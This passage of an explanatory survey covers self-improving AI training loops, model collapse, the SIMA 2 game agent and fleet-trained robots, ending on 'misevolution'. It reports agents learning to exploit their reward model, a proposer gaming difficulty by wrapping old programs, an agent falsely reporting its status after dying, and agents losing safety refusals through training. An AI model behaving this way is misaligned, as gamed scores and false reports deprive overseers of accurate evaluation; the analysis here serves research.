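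Tool-R0's average fell to 30.4% when it used one set of weights for both roles, as Absolute Zero does. Acikgoz and colleagues suggest that learning to invent varied requests and learning to make precise tool calls require different changes to the weights.

### Do these loops keep improving?

Most of these systems level off, and small models level off first. Absolute Zero's 3-billion-parameter model stopped improving on code-reasoning tests after about 200 training steps, while the larger models kept improving. When Acikgoz and colleagues extended Tool-R0 to five rounds, the two smaller models peaked around the third round, and the largest was still improving in the fifth.

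*R-Diverse* (2026) reports that R-Zero, a similar loop without a code executor, typically stalls or gets worse after three rounds. Agent0's published results end at the third round, so they don't show whether Agent0 avoids this problem.

A lack of new problems seems to be the main cause. *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) studied a loop modeled on Absolute Zero for up to 700 steps. Accuracy rose quickly for the first 160 steps, while the proposer was still contributing new problems. It then rose more slowly as the solver practiced on stored problems, and stopped rising after about step 440. By the end, fewer than 1% of proposals entered the training pool, mainly because few were at a useful difficulty.

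Problems can also look more varied than they are. *R-Diverse* attributes R-Zero's decline to questions that differ in wording but exercise the same reasoning skills. Its own system, which measures variety by skill and across rounds, kept improving for five rounds. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) likewise finds that the proposer's questions stop changing early in training, at about the time the solver stops improving, and that standard measures of diversity do not detect this.

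Zhao and colleagues tried two simple remedies that didn't work well. One was to start from human-written programs from LeetCode, a coding practice site. The model did better on coding at first but leveled off at about the same score as without them, and it did worse on mathematics. The other was to have the proposer build new programs out of old ones so that difficulty would grow automatically, but the model often wrote a program that just called the old one and returned its result.

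### Model collapse

Model collapse is a gradual loss of variety in a model that trains repeatedly on unfiltered model output. Each round draws a finite sample from the previous model, and rare topics can drop out by chance. If 1% of a model's problems concern graphs and the next model learns from 100 of them, the chance that none concerns graphs is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. A model trained only on that sample has no examples to relearn the topic from. Real training sets are larger and models lose topics more gradually, but further rounds don't restore what was lost. Errors can also build up, because each model learns from the previous model's mistakes. The experiment with thirty rewrites of expert skills showed a similar loss in text, and the details that only the expert had supplied disappeared first.

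Three conditions help prevent it. An outside check removes errors, keeping the original data makes rare material available in every round, and varied tasks stop the model from practicing on an increasingly narrow range of problems.

To test the first condition, Pu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to predict the output of programs it wrote itself, with or without a check that each program runs and returns the same output twice. They also varied whether the solver earned its reward by matching Python's output or the model's other answers. Before this training, the model scored about 14%.

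| Solver's reward | Programs checked | Programs unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| Matches Python's output | 71% | 0.2–0.6% |
| Agrees with the model's other answers | 67% | 0.2–0.7% |

Every model trained without the check ended near zero, while even a solver that never saw a correct answer improved with it. This failure was faster and more complete than the gradual loss that "model collapse" usually refers to. Unchecked programs may depend on chance, such as the order in which Python lists a set's members, so a reward based on the real output becomes noise. A solver rewarded for agreement instead learns to give the same answer every time, whether or not it is right.

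The check didn't have to be perfect. When the solver was rewarded for agreement, accuracy was still 65% with 20% of the failed programs getting through, but it fell to 0.4% when 40% got through.

But an outside check doesn't keep the tasks varied. *CompassPlay* also trained models to propose and prove theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every proof. The proposer was given a theorem the solver had already proved, and received a higher reward if the new theorem's gradient was close to the old one's. By round 75, near-copies of the old theorems made up 96% of the new ones that qualified for this reward. Many of these copies changed only the names. Multiplying the reward by a measure of novelty reduced the copying.

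None of the three main systems meets all the conditions:

| System | Outside check on answers | Original data in training | Way of keeping tasks varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero | yes, Python | none | shows old problems and asks for a different one |
| Agent0 | no, majority vote | none | penalty for similar questions in a batch |
| Tool-R0 | partly, consistency checks | none | sets a subject and number of tools for each task, removes near-duplicates |

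Absolute Zero stores old problems, but the model wrote those too, so they can't restore anything it has lost. Some developers penalize a model for drifting too far from its original version, which might partly make up for the lack of original data. Absolute Zero has no such penalty. Pu and colleagues used one, and their models still collapsed without the check on programs.

### When no program can check the answer

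A code executor can't check most of what people ask a model to do. A program can confirm that a travel claim is in the database, but not that an apology to a customer has the right tone.

A majority vote like Agent0's needs no program, but it can reward ambiguous questions because the system can't distinguish them from hard ones by the votes alone. If a curriculum agent asks which European city is the most beautiful and five of ten attempts answer Paris, Agent0's formula gives the question the highest possible uncertainty score, and training then treats Paris as the correct answer.

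Agreement worked well in the experiment by Pu and colleagues, but that doesn't solve this problem, because Python had already filtered out the ambiguous programs. A loop for essays or advice would need another way to filter its tasks.

*Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) describes two further difficulties with such open-ended tasks. Without a measure of success, the proposer can't estimate how hard a task is, so it may alternate between trivial tasks and ones too hard to learn from. It also tends to write neat, familiar tasks and neglect rarer material such as subtle metaphors, which is how model collapse begins. When Gemini proposes game tasks for SIMA 2, the agent can at least try them out in the game world.

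People can supply some of what is missing without writing the whole training set. In *CompassPlay*, 32 reference problems guided the model in writing thousands of its own, and Pu and colleagues suggest adding outside tasks from time to time. But the reference problems came with correct solutions, and Python still checked the model's tasks. Neither approach has yet been shown to help a loop get better at questions whose answers are a matter of judgment.

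## SIMA 2: a game-playing agent trained on its own play

SIMA 2, an agent that Google DeepMind announced in November 2025, learns from its own play in video games. Few commercial games let outside software check whether a player has completed a task such as finding a campfire, whereas Python can check the puzzles that Absolute Zero writes for itself. SIMA 2 uses Gemini models instead. One sets tasks, the agent attempts them, and another scores recordings of the attempts. The agent then trains on the scored attempts, so everything it learns is stored in its weights.

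### From screen images to key presses

SIMA 2 is a version of Gemini Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller and faster models. It receives an instruction and recent images of the screen, and writes text that software converts into key presses, clicks and mouse movements. It has no access to the game's internal data, whereas Voyager had a programming interface that made its job much easier. The games researcher Julian Togelius calls playing in real time from images alone "hard mode" (*Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3*, NYU Tandon).

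*SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) describes training in three research simulations and seven commercial games, including No Man's Sky and Valheim. Most of the data came from people playing. Some players recorded themselves and described their actions afterwards. Others worked in pairs, one giving instructions and the other playing, so that each instruction came before the actions it caused. Gemini Pro then added written reasoning and dialogue to a small set of good recordings, because they don't include what the player was thinking.

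After the agent learned to imitate this data, the developers trained it with reinforcement learning on tasks that a program could check. Contractors suggested most of these tasks, and the developers kept only those that a person could finish within the time limit.

### Why the training data included more than games

The developers mixed the gameplay with ordinary Gemini training data. A model that trains only on key presses can lose its earlier abilities, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. SIMA 2 needs those abilities to follow instructions such as "Go to the house colored like a ripe tomato."

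The mixture only partly prevented forgetting. The table shows how SIMA 2's scores differ from those of the original Gemini model, as a percentage of the original score.

| Test | After imitation | After reinforcement learning too |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | −4.0% | −8.4% |
| AIME (mathematics) | −25.5% | −15.4% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | −16.3% | −19.5% |

The SIMA Team calls these losses minor, which understates drops of 15–20%. It also gives no scores for a version trained on gameplay alone, so it isn't clear how much the mixture helped.

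The case for including gameplay was stronger. Without it, Flash-Lite succeeded at only 3.2% of the programmatically checked tasks in the training environments, and the larger Gemini Pro at 7.0%. The team concluded that competence in 3D worlds doesn't emerge from training on text and images. That conclusion may be out of date. *From Game Generation to Game Playing* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gemini 4 Argon, a general model, succeeded at 82.7% of the Minecraft tasks in the OpenHA benchmark. The two sets of tasks are too different to compare directly, but general models can do far more in some 3D games than they could in 2025.

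### Games the agent hadn't played

SIMA 2 did fairly well in new games even before it practiced in them. In its training environments, it roughly doubled the success rate of its predecessor, SIMA 1, and came close to experienced human players. The team then tested it in two games it had not trained on: ASKA, a Viking survival game from 2024, and Minecraft, with 50 task types from the MineDojo benchmark. SIMA 2 beat SIMA 1 by more than ten percentage points in both. In Minecraft, it succeeded at 26 of the 50 task types, compared with two for SIMA 1.

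People new to these games succeeded on their first attempt about 19% of the time on a sample of the Minecraft tasks and 32% on a sample of the ASKA tasks. The team warns against drawing strong conclusions from comparing these results with the agent's, because people tended to run out of time and the agent to explore badly.

### The practice loop

Self-improvement starts from this agent and repeats five steps:

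1. A Gemini model called the task setter looks at the running game and gives an instruction that the agent can probably carry out from there.
2. The agent attempts the task.
3. A second Gemini model, the reward model, watches the video and scores it from 0 to 100. Its scoring guide covers whether the agent completed the task and whether it avoided unnecessary actions. A score of 50 or more counts as a success.
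4. The system stores the attempt with its score.
5. The developers train the next version of the agent on the stored attempts.

The task setter can also use the agent's scores on different skills to assign more practice on the weak ones. Like Voyager's curriculum, it works from a prompt, whereas Absolute Zero trains its proposer. The paper doesn't specify how the scores affect training, for example whether the system discards low-scoring attempts or gives them less weight.

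According to Google DeepMind's *SIMA 2* (2025), the announcement that preceded the paper, the agent can learn a new game this way without additional human data. That is true of demonstrations, but people still provided the gameplay used to train the starting agent, chose the practice worlds, and wrote the prompts for the task setter and the reward model. They also compared pairs of recordings, and the team adjusted the scoring guide to match the preferences from those comparisons.

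### Practice in ASKA

The first experiment used a fixed set of tasks in ASKA, such as gathering berries, sleeping in a shelter and walking to a rain collector. The starting agent reached 50 points on less than a quarter of them. After repeated rounds of practice and training, the agent passed 50 on all of them, and its average score was higher than that of people who had played the game for several hours. The paper plots the scores, but its text doesn't give the number of tasks or rounds.

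This doesn't establish that the agent plays better than those people. The reward model that scored the final attempts had also scored the practice, so the agent, unlike the people, had many rounds in which to learn what that model rewards. The final test also used the tasks the agent had practiced. The SIMA Team compared SIMA 2 with SIMA 1 using programs that could check some ASKA tasks from text on the screen, but it reports the gains from practice on the fixed tasks only in the reward model's scores.

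The second experiment used the full loop, with Gemini setting tasks that would help the agent advance in the game. ASKA's crafting menu is unlike those in the training games and gave the agent trouble at first, so Gemini focused the tasks on it until the agent learned to use it. A person then instructed the agent through the game's technology tree, the order in which players unlock tools and buildings. The agent got much further than the original SIMA 2 and built a shelter within an hour.

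The shelter is better evidence of learning because it exists in the game regardless of the reward model's score. Building it was also the closest thing in ASKA to a test on tasks outside the fixed set. But a person gave the instructions, so the test doesn't show that the agent could plan the steps it carried out.

### Practice in generated worlds

Genie 3 is a Google DeepMind model that generates a 3D world from a text description or an image and updates it as the user presses keys, so an agent can practice in endless new places. The SIMA Team had SIMA 2 practice in city scenes and tested it in natural landscapes. Most tasks involved finding something, such as a lollipop in a candy store or a red mushroom.

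Scores rose on nearly all the practice tasks, often by 25 points or more. They also rose on most of the test tasks, even though the agent had never practiced in natural landscapes. This is the paper's best evidence that practice can teach something general, but the tasks were fairly simple, and the same reward model again scored both the practice and the test. The gains are relative to the starting agent's scores, not human scores.

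Things in generated worlds can also change when they shouldn't, a problem that ordinary games mostly avoid. *Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) announced a successor with sound and more advanced physics, but Google acknowledges that objects and details can still drift over time, according to *Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through* (Popular AI, 2026). The article gives the hypothetical example of a visitor who returns to a castle and finds an extra tower. Such drift could make a training task impossible. If the mushroom vanishes while the agent is walking toward it, the agent gets a low score even though it acted correctly.

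### How far to trust the scores

The SIMA Team calibrated the reward model on a small set of recordings and doesn't report how often the finished version was wrong. Errors probably matter most in the early rounds, when few attempts succeed. With the error rates from the first section's example, 24% of the attempts counted as successes are failures when a quarter of all attempts succeed, compared with about 1% when 90% succeed.

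An agent that gets through the early rounds therefore produces cleaner data, but one that starts out weak may never get that far. The calculation uses fixed error rates, but training could raise them because it reinforces any behavior the reward model overrates.

A similar loop went badly wrong in *GameBoyWorlds* (Ashok, Shen and colleagues, 2026). The researchers used Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google, to play five series of Game Boy games. The agent practiced only in the first game of each series. It proposed tasks, attempted them and judged its own success. If it judged an attempt successful, it tried the task again after a few random button presses, and the system saved the second attempt if the agent judged that one successful too. The researchers then trained a model to imitate the saved attempts.

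Across 500 test tasks, the agent's success rate fell from 40.7% to 22.6%. In Pokémon Red it fell from 38.8% to 8.2%, and the losses were greater in games where the agent hadn't practiced. Ashok and colleagues suspect that the agent misjudged its successes, but they didn't test this explanation. Catastrophic forgetting may also have contributed. SIMA 2 had several advantages over this agent, including a separate judge calibrated to human preferences and a starting policy trained on human play. Even so, the experiment shows that an agent can practice for a long time and perform much worse afterward.

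### Ways to avoid a scoring model

Programs can check success more reliably if the developers control the game, so Liu and colleagues had a coding agent write the games as well as the tasks. For each game, the agent also wrote a verifier and a scripted expert. The expert could read the exact position of everything in the game but had to act through the keyboard and mouse. The system kept only recordings that the verifier accepted.

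The researchers also tested the verifiers. Two tasks might use the same scene, with one asking the player to shoot all the red targets and the other all the blue ones, and the verifier had to reject a player who shot the wrong color. A player who stood still or pressed random keys also had to fail nearly every time.

A 4-billion-parameter model trained on 150 hours of this play reached 69.6% on OpenHA. The best earlier policy trained on games scored 64.5% after training on about 22,000 hours of gameplay. Liu and colleagues chose which skills to practice partly based on the tasks in public benchmarks, which may have raised the model's score. Their model imitates scripts instead of learning from its own attempts.

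Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Think Offline, Act in Real Time*, trained an agent on its own play. They picked 395 browser games that display a score and used a program to read it, so no model had to judge success. Their 2-billion-parameter agent, RTC-2B, first imitated a 27-billion-parameter model and then trained by reinforcement learning. On 31 tasks from other games, imitation raised its average progress toward the goal from 5.1% to 17.7%, and reinforcement learning raised it to 21.8%. The larger model also scored 21.8% with the same settings. This approach only works for games whose score reflects what the developers want the agent to learn.

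*Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models* (2026) describes a third approach. A video model generates images of what should happen next, and the agent learns to produce the matching actions through its own play, without scores or recordings of anyone's key presses. In Minecraft, the agent started from scratch with the goal of getting wood. It did as well on early-game items as a version trained with recorded actions.

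### No skills to read

SIMA 2 doesn't save skills in any readable form, so nobody can look up or edit what it learned about ASKA's crafting menu.

Qiu and colleagues compared this kind of learning with learning stored in code. They used GameWorld, a set of 170 tasks in 34 games, with only the screen as input. RTC-2B played the games directly. Qwen3.8-27B instead wrote a program that played without help from the model, then watched recordings of the program's play and revised it, with up to eight one-minute tries. In Edge Surf, where the target was 800 points, the first program scored 751 and the second scored 893.

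| Method | Average progress | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| RTC-2B, one attempt | 30.9% | 12.7% |
| RTC-2B, best of four attempts | 44.6% | 23.5% |
| Program, best of up to eight tries | 47.8% | 27.8% |

The last row takes the best of several tries. When RTC-2B also gets several attempts, the 17-point gap between the first and last rows, which the paper emphasizes, shrinks to about three points. The model that wrote the program was also much larger than RTC-2B. When Qwen3.8-27B both wrote the programs and played directly on a subset of 31 tasks, the programs averaged 32.3% and direct play 26.5%, a difference that could be due to chance.

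The programs do clearly improve faster at a single game. The researchers also had GPT-6 Astra lead further training of RTC-2B on Stack, a game about dropping blocks onto a tower. The average tower height rose from 1.75 to 3.25 layers, far short of the goal of 30. A program written by hand completed the tower in 14 of 16 games in a simulator. But like the robot programs, each of these programs handles only the task it was written for.

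Written advice is not always better than trained weights either. Ashok and colleagues also had a model write guides to the Game Boy games from recordings of an agent rewarded for reaching unfamiliar screens. The guides raised success in Bomberman Pocket from 72% to 88% but lowered it by more than a quarter in one of the Deja Vu games. Average success rose only from 40.7% to 41.5%, though this was still the best result of any self-improvement method they tried.

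### Short memory and long tasks

Google DeepMind lists short memory and difficulty with long tasks among SIMA 2's main limits. The agent keeps only a short history because it has to act in real time, and reading a longer history would slow it down.

Qiu and colleagues explain that slow responses hurt because they force a model to plan further ahead. Suppose a model takes L seconds to choose each batch of actions. The actions already in the queue have to last at least L seconds in the meantime, and the new batch has to last at least another L seconds, until the next one arrives. The last action in each batch therefore finishes at least 2L seconds after the latest image the model received before choosing it. The 27-billion-parameter model typically took 3.9 seconds, so it had to plan almost eight seconds ahead. RTC-2B took 2.6 seconds and had to plan about five seconds ahead.

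The SIMA Team partly got around the memory limit by adding a slower model, Gemini Pro, which periodically reviews recent video, writes itself a summary and gives SIMA 2 its next instruction. With this help, SIMA 2 followed a diagram for building a campfire through several steps. The team gives examples but doesn't report success rates.

Another group at Google DeepMind has since completed a far longer task by having agents write programs instead of acting in real time from images. In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026) gave four agents the goal of defeating the Ender Dragon, the game's final boss. The programs ran through Mineflayer, the interface that Voyager used, and the agents received text in return. They were given no skill library and no training for the game. They won after 27 hours and 14 minutes, having written 2,783 programs and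 died 605 times.

Unlike SIMA 2, these agents kept what they learned in notes and code that people can read. For example, after many failed attempts to kill the dragon, one agent worked out that crystals on nearby towers were healing it, and the team spent the next few hours destroying them. The agents' reports weren't always reliable. One agent burned to death and, a second later, announced that it was coming back with supplies. A teammate pointed out the contradiction.

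Faldor and colleagues ran the team only once and didn't test a team without shared notes, so they can't show how much the notes contributed. But the agents did reuse their code. Nineteen minutes into the run, one agent warned the others about a quirk in Mineflayer's crafting function and explained how to avoid it. A helper function with the fix appears in 655 programs, almost a quarter of them all, and all four agents used it.

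## Robot fleets that train on their own deployment data

A real robot can't restart a task as easily as SIMA 2 can in a game. In the largest experiment described below, each robot finished only about 15 attempts an hour. Running the same policy on many robots produces attempts faster. The robots send records of their attempts to a central computer, which trains a better policy on the pooled records and sends the update to every robot. This training changes the weights of a vision-language-action model, whereas ASPIRE and ReSkill store what they learn as programs.

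### RoboCat and π*0.6

RoboCat, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, was an early general-purpose robot model that trained on its own practice. People demonstrated a new task, and a copy of the model learned from the demonstrations and then practiced alone. The recordings joined the training data for the next version. According to *Learning while Deploying* (Wang, Li, et al., 2026), RoboCat relied on imitating recorded actions.

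In November 2025 the company Physical Intelligence used reinforcement learning to train π*0.6. Its method, RECAP, combines demonstrations, the robot's own attempts, and corrections from people who take over when the robot makes a mistake. A second network estimates at each moment how well the attempt is going. RECAP labels a movement as good if this estimate rises enough or if a person made it, and as bad otherwise. The policy trains on both good and bad movements, with their labels, and when deployed it always receives the "good" label. Wang and colleagues credit the method with substantial gains on individual tasks, but object that it adapts slowly to new situations because it collects a batch of data, trains, and then redeploys.

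### What a failed attempt can teach

Imitation makes every recorded action more likely, including the mistake that caused a failure. The recording doesn't show which of several thousand movements was the mistake, so the filtering methods described earlier discard failed attempts.

Reinforcement learning can use them by estimating how promising each action was. Write Q(s, a) for the value of taking action a in situation s. Training moves this estimate toward

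r + γV(s′),

where s′ is the situation about a second later and V(s′) is its estimated value. The reward r is 1 if the task has just ended in success and 0 otherwise, and γ is slightly below 1, so that distant successes count for less.

Suppose a robot making tea rinses the leaves correctly and then drops the pot. In another attempt, it rinses the leaves and finishes the job. Because the second attempt succeeded, the situation after rinsing gets a high value, so the rinsing in the failed attempt also gets credit, even though that attempt earned no reward. No attempt recovers after the pot is dropped, so the value of that situation falls toward zero. The robot can then learn from the failed attempt to repeat the rinsing and avoid the drop, without anyone marking where the attempt went wrong.

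Skill1 also learned from failures by comparing 16 attempts at the same task. Such methods need too many attempts to be practical on real robots, so the systems in this section reuse old recordings.

### Learning While Deploying: 16 robots and eight tasks

Wang and colleagues trained a single policy for eight tasks on 16 two-armed robots. Four tasks involve restocking a grocery store, such as putting goods in a freezer. The other four take three to five minutes each: brewing tea, mixing a cocktail, making fruit juice and packing shoes. Training has four steps:

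1. The policy, which starts from Physical Intelligence's π0.5 model, imitates 337 hours of human demonstrations.
2. It then trains by reinforcement learning on 652 hours of recordings. These include the demonstrations, 128 hours of attempts by earlier policies, and 188 hours in which people deliberately explored ways to fail.
3. The 16 robots work for four hours, producing about 60 robot-hours of new data. A person can take over when a robot needs correcting.
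4. Meanwhile, a central computer trains on an equal mix of old and new data and sends the robots an updated policy every 50 training steps. A finished attempt typically becomes available for training within a minute.

The value estimates must handle very mixed data. Imagine ten recorded actions in similar situations, seven with an estimated value of 0.1 and three with 0.9. Their average is 0.34, which hides that a good action exists. Wang and colleagues' system learns the whole spread of values and uses a high point in it, such as the 80th percentile, which here is 0.9. When the spread suggests high uncertainty, the system uses a lower point to avoid overconfidence. Replacing this method with a single-number estimate lowered the final score on the long tasks from 91% to 78%.

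The next problem is getting these values into the policy. The policy produces about a second of movement at a time by starting from random numbers and refining them in several steps. The value network can indicate how to change the finished movement to raise its value, but tracing that change back through all the refining steps is slow and unstable. The system instead converts it into a separate correction for each step. In theory, the policy then moves toward

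π_new(a | s) ∝ π_old(a | s) · exp(Q(s, a)/λ),

where π_old is the policy that learned by imitation and λ controls how far the new one may depart from it. The researchers set λ to 2. If two movements were equally likely and have values of 0.9 and 0.1, their probabilities become about 60% and 40%. That is a gentle push, but a four-minute task contains some 240 such choices.

| Training | Grocery tasks | Long tasks | All eight |
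|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of demonstrations | 84% | 68% | 76% |
| HG-DAgger (imitation, with people correcting the robot) | 96% | 73% | 85% |
| RECAP | 95% | 77% | 85% |
| Learning While Deploying, before the fleet's new data | 97% | 79% | 88% |
| Learning While Deploying, after it | 99% | 91% | 95% |

Judges scored each step of a long task, giving half marks for a small flaw or a single retry, so a robot that completes seven of eight steps and ruins the last one scores 88%. The figures for long tasks are therefore not the share of attempts that succeeded.

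The comparison with HG-DAgger also gave the new method an advantage. Both started from the same imitation policy and collected about 60 robot-hours, but Learning While Deploying had another 316 hours of old attempts and deliberate failures. The last two rows more cleanly show the effect of the fleet's new data, which added 12 points on the long tasks. Wang and colleagues didn't run the method on one robot, so the experiment doesn't show whether the policy learns more from a fleet than it would from one robot in the same number of hours.

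### Collective Experience Learning: up to 96 robots

*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), by researchers at Tsinghua University and the companies AgiBot and Infinigence AI, goes back to imitation. Its approach, Collective Experience Learning, uses failures to choose which successes the policy should train on.

People first demonstrate each task and correct the robots as they work. After that they supply no more movements. For every attempt, an operator only marks success or failure and resets the scene. Suppose a robot is packing a phone and the lid topples off the box:

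1. The system takes up to three seconds of images and joint positions from just before the end of the failed attempt.
2. It searches the fleet's successful attempts for the ten passages that most resemble this one, which may come from other robots.
3. It adds a second to each end of those passages and makes the policy train on them more often.

Each stretch of movement has a priority w that sets how often the policy trains on it. After a failure, the update is

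w ← 0.88w + overlap,

where the overlap is 1 for a stretch that lies entirely within a retrieved passage and 0 for one outside. New stretches start at 0.5. One retrieval raises a matching stretch to 1.44 while the others fall to 0.44, so the policy trains on it more than three times as often.

The researchers trained a separate policy for each of five tasks and tested each one 120 times on two robots that had not supplied training data. The last column shows RLT, a reinforcement-learning method that ran on one robot with human corrections.

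| Task | Fleet size | Demonstrations only | After human corrections | After fleet experience | One robot with RLT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arranging flowers | 16 | 35.8% | 98.3% | 99.2% | 95.0% |
| Folding a T-shirt | 16 | 65.0% | 85.8% | 98.3% | 88.3% |
| Charging a phone | 16 | 15.8% | 60.0% | 97.5% | 75.8% |
| Assembling a stool | 32 | 63.3% | 81.7% | 93.3% | 80.8% |
| Packing a phone | 96 | 1.7% | 79.2% | 98.3% | 85.0% |

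Fleet training and RLT both started from the policy already trained on human corrections. Fleet training raised the average success rate from 81.0% to 97.3%. People operating the robots by remote control averaged 80.7% on the same tasks.

For phone packing, the single robot learned from about 40 attempts, whereas the 96 robots made 9,834 in one working day, or about 660 robot-hours. A fleet of 16 reached 86.7%, hardly better than the single robot. The fleet's advantages were that it eventually got much further and needed no human corrections at this stage. The comparison with RECAP, which reached 75.0% on phone packing, is also unequal, because RECAP had one round of training and 458 new attempts.

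### When more practice makes the policy worse

Small fleets lowered the success rate on phone packing from 79.2% to 50.8% with four robots and 70.8% with eight. Larger fleets raised it to 86.7% with 16 robots, 92.5% with 32 and 95.0% with 64. The researchers suggest that a small fleet may not produce enough varied successes to match its failures. They gave every robot the same amount of time, so larger fleets also had more data, and the experiment can't separate the benefit of more robots from that of more attempts.

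Training on data from only one robot can be especially harmful. When people corrected a single robot on the stool task and the policy imitated the corrections, success on the two test robots fell from 63.3% to 1.7%. The policy may have overfit to one robot's surroundings and one operator's habits.

Imitating the fleet's successes without using its failures also made the policy worse. Successful attempts alone mostly demonstrate what the policy can already do. With 16 robots packing phones, training equally on all recent successes left the policy at 64.2%, about 15 points below its starting score. Choosing passages that matched its failures raised the score to 86.7%.

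### ROBO-COP: improving the planner and the policy

The coding agents described earlier can rewrite a robot's program but can't improve a learned policy it calls. *Co-Evolving Robot Orchestrators and Policies through Deployment* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents ROBO-COP, a system that improves both. Its planner, Gemini 3.8 Flash, writes programs that combine scripted movements with calls to the learned policy π0.5, and keeps notes on what works.

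After each attempt, one AI judge divides the record into skills, such as "pick up the coffee cup", and assesses them from the code and logs. A second judge checks images from the video. A skill that both accept becomes training data for ROBO-COP to imitate, even if the attempt later failed.

Another model decides when the data justifies training. ROBO-COP then tries the new policy on real work, with the old one as a backup, and adopts it only if the target skills have improved and nothing else has become much worse. It also marks as unverified any notes that advise against using the policy. Otherwise, the planner might never try a grasp that the new policy can now perform.

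On ten simulated tasks, ROBO-COP solved 73.8% of test trials, compared with 64.8% for the same system with a fixed policy. Training on a regular schedule and deploying every result gave only 65.8%. The checks rejected 5 of 12 new policies. More than half of the nine-point gain came from one block-sorting task, on which the fixed-policy system fell to 6%.

The researchers also tested three tasks on a real robot, with 50 learning attempts and 20 test trials per task. Average success rose from 38.3% to 50.0%, but all of that gain came from one task, moving a lid to a towel and a pot's contents to a plate, where successes rose from 7 to 14 out of 20. On the second task, ROBO-COP trained a new policy and rejected it. On the third it skipped training, and when the researchers forced it to train, success fell from 40% to 20%. The real-robot evidence for improvement is therefore thin, but ROBO-COP's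 decisions not to change the policy look sound.

### CoachSI: naming the next step

A policy that can pick up a mug and start a microwave may still stall halfway through a task that requires both. In *CoachSI*, Tao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied such stalls in simulated kitchens. Once a policy had stalled, it made no further progress in 97% of continuations.

Telling the policy the correct next step made it 4.6 times as likely to complete that step, a gain of 10.5 percentage points. Those figures imply a rise from about 3% to about 13%. Tao and colleagues conclude that the policy has the skill and lacks only the instruction, although most stalled robots stayed stuck even with the right instruction.

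CoachSI collects training data with help from a vision-language model, Qwen3.8-27B. Before every short batch of movements, whether or not the robot has stalled, the model looks at the camera images and picks the next step from a prepared list. The system keeps the successful attempts and replaces the step-by-step instructions with the original request. The robot's policy trains on these records and then works without the vision-language model's help.

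| Version | Success on 18 long tasks |
|---|---|
| Original policy | 47.4% |
| Original policy with the coach always present | 41.9% |
| Trained on more human demonstrations | 49.4% |
| Trained on its own successes | 51.9% |
| Trained on coached successes, coach sees images | 56.8% |
| Trained on coached successes, coach reads the simulator's state | 59.3% |

The last four versions had the same amount of training data. A real robot has no simulator state to read, so 56.8% is the better guide to what the method might achieve outside simulation.

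Keeping the coach always present lowered success because it interrupted attempts that the policy would have completed alone. But the coach also solved 28.7% of the episodes that the policy failed alone. Training benefits from those extra successes and discards the attempts that the coach spoiled. Replacing the instructions afterwards also matters, since success was only 51.7% without that step.

### VLAW: practice in a learned simulation

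*VLAW* (Guo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) adds simulated practice to a small number of real attempts. The simulator is a video model, called a world model, that predicts what a robot's cameras would show after a given movement. The policy acts in the predicted video much as SIMA 2 acts in the worlds that Genie 3 generates.

World models that learn mainly from successful demonstrations tend to predict success too often. Guo and colleagues replayed 50 recorded interactions, 20 of which had failed in reality. A world model trained on demonstrations predicted success in 11 of those 20. After it also trained on the robot's own attempts, including the failures, it predicted success in only one. Failed attempts are therefore useful for training the world model too, although the policy imitates only successes.

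The researchers tested five tasks that are hard to simulate by conventional means, such as opening a book, scooping peanuts and wiping marks off a whiteboard. The policy began with 25 demonstrations per task. In each of two rounds, the robot made 50 real attempts per task and the world model generated 500 more. An AI judge identified the successful generated attempts, and the policy trained on these and the real successes.

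Success rose by 39.2 percentage points over the starting policy. Training on the same number of real attempts without the generated ones gave 11.6 points less, so most of the gain came from real practice. The generated attempts still helped considerably, and nobody had to reset a scene for them.

### Labels, resets and safety

| System | What people do while the robot learns | Physical safety measures |
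|---|---|---|
| Learning While Deploying | take over when a robot needs correcting | human takeover |
| Collective Experience Learning | label every attempt, reset every scene, watch the robots | human monitoring, joint limits, rejection of outdated commands |
| ROBO-COP | reset scenes (AI judges label the skills) | planner that avoids collisions in scripted movements, AI monitor that can stop a movement |
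| CoachSI | nothing in the simulated practice | none, since no real robot moves |
| VLAW | reset scenes, watch the robot, label real attempts | human monitoring |

All five systems also depend on earlier human work. Even in CoachSI, human demonstrations make up 80% of the samples in the final training.

Labeling an attempt takes much less skill than demonstrating a task, but the work still grows with the fleet. The 96 robots finished about 24 attempts a minute, so the operators together had to label and reset one every two and a half seconds. On average, only 65 robots were moving at a time, while the others waited for a reset, a repair or the start of their next attempt. The robots also worked at one site on one rehearsed task, and a robot in an ordinary shop would have no operator to put the goods back after every attempt.

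AI judges can take over the labeling, as ROBO-COP shows, though VLAW's judge needed human labels from the first round before it was accurate enough. Resets are harder to automate, and the main way to avoid them so far is to practice in simulation.

The safety measures mostly protect a robot during operation and do little to make the policy itself more careful. ROBO-COP's collision-avoiding planner covers scripted movements, while the learned policy sends its own commands to the arm. If the software controlling a robot crashes and restarts, Collective Experience Learning discards any late command that was computed for the robot's earlier position.

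Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not explicitly account for safe execution. Its reward depends only on whether the task succeeds, so a robot that knocks something over can earn as much as a careful one unless the definition of success rules this out. The tests in *Learning from Fleet Experience* included a few such restrictions. A robot failed at flower arranging if it moved the vase more than two centimeters, and at stool assembly if it poked the table.

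## Self-evolving agents that become less safe without an attacker

Learning While Deploying rewards a robot only for completing its task, and most software agents learn from equally narrow feedback. Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, but an agent that learns from such feedback to complete more tasks may also learn to refuse less. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) uses the term misevolution for this loss of safety, which comes from the agent's own learning rather than from an attacker.

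Shao and colleagues divide an agent into four parts that can change: the model's weights, the memory, the tools, and the workflow, which is the order in which the agent calls models and tools. They describe the designer's goal as maximizing

Σ u(τᵢ, rᵢ),

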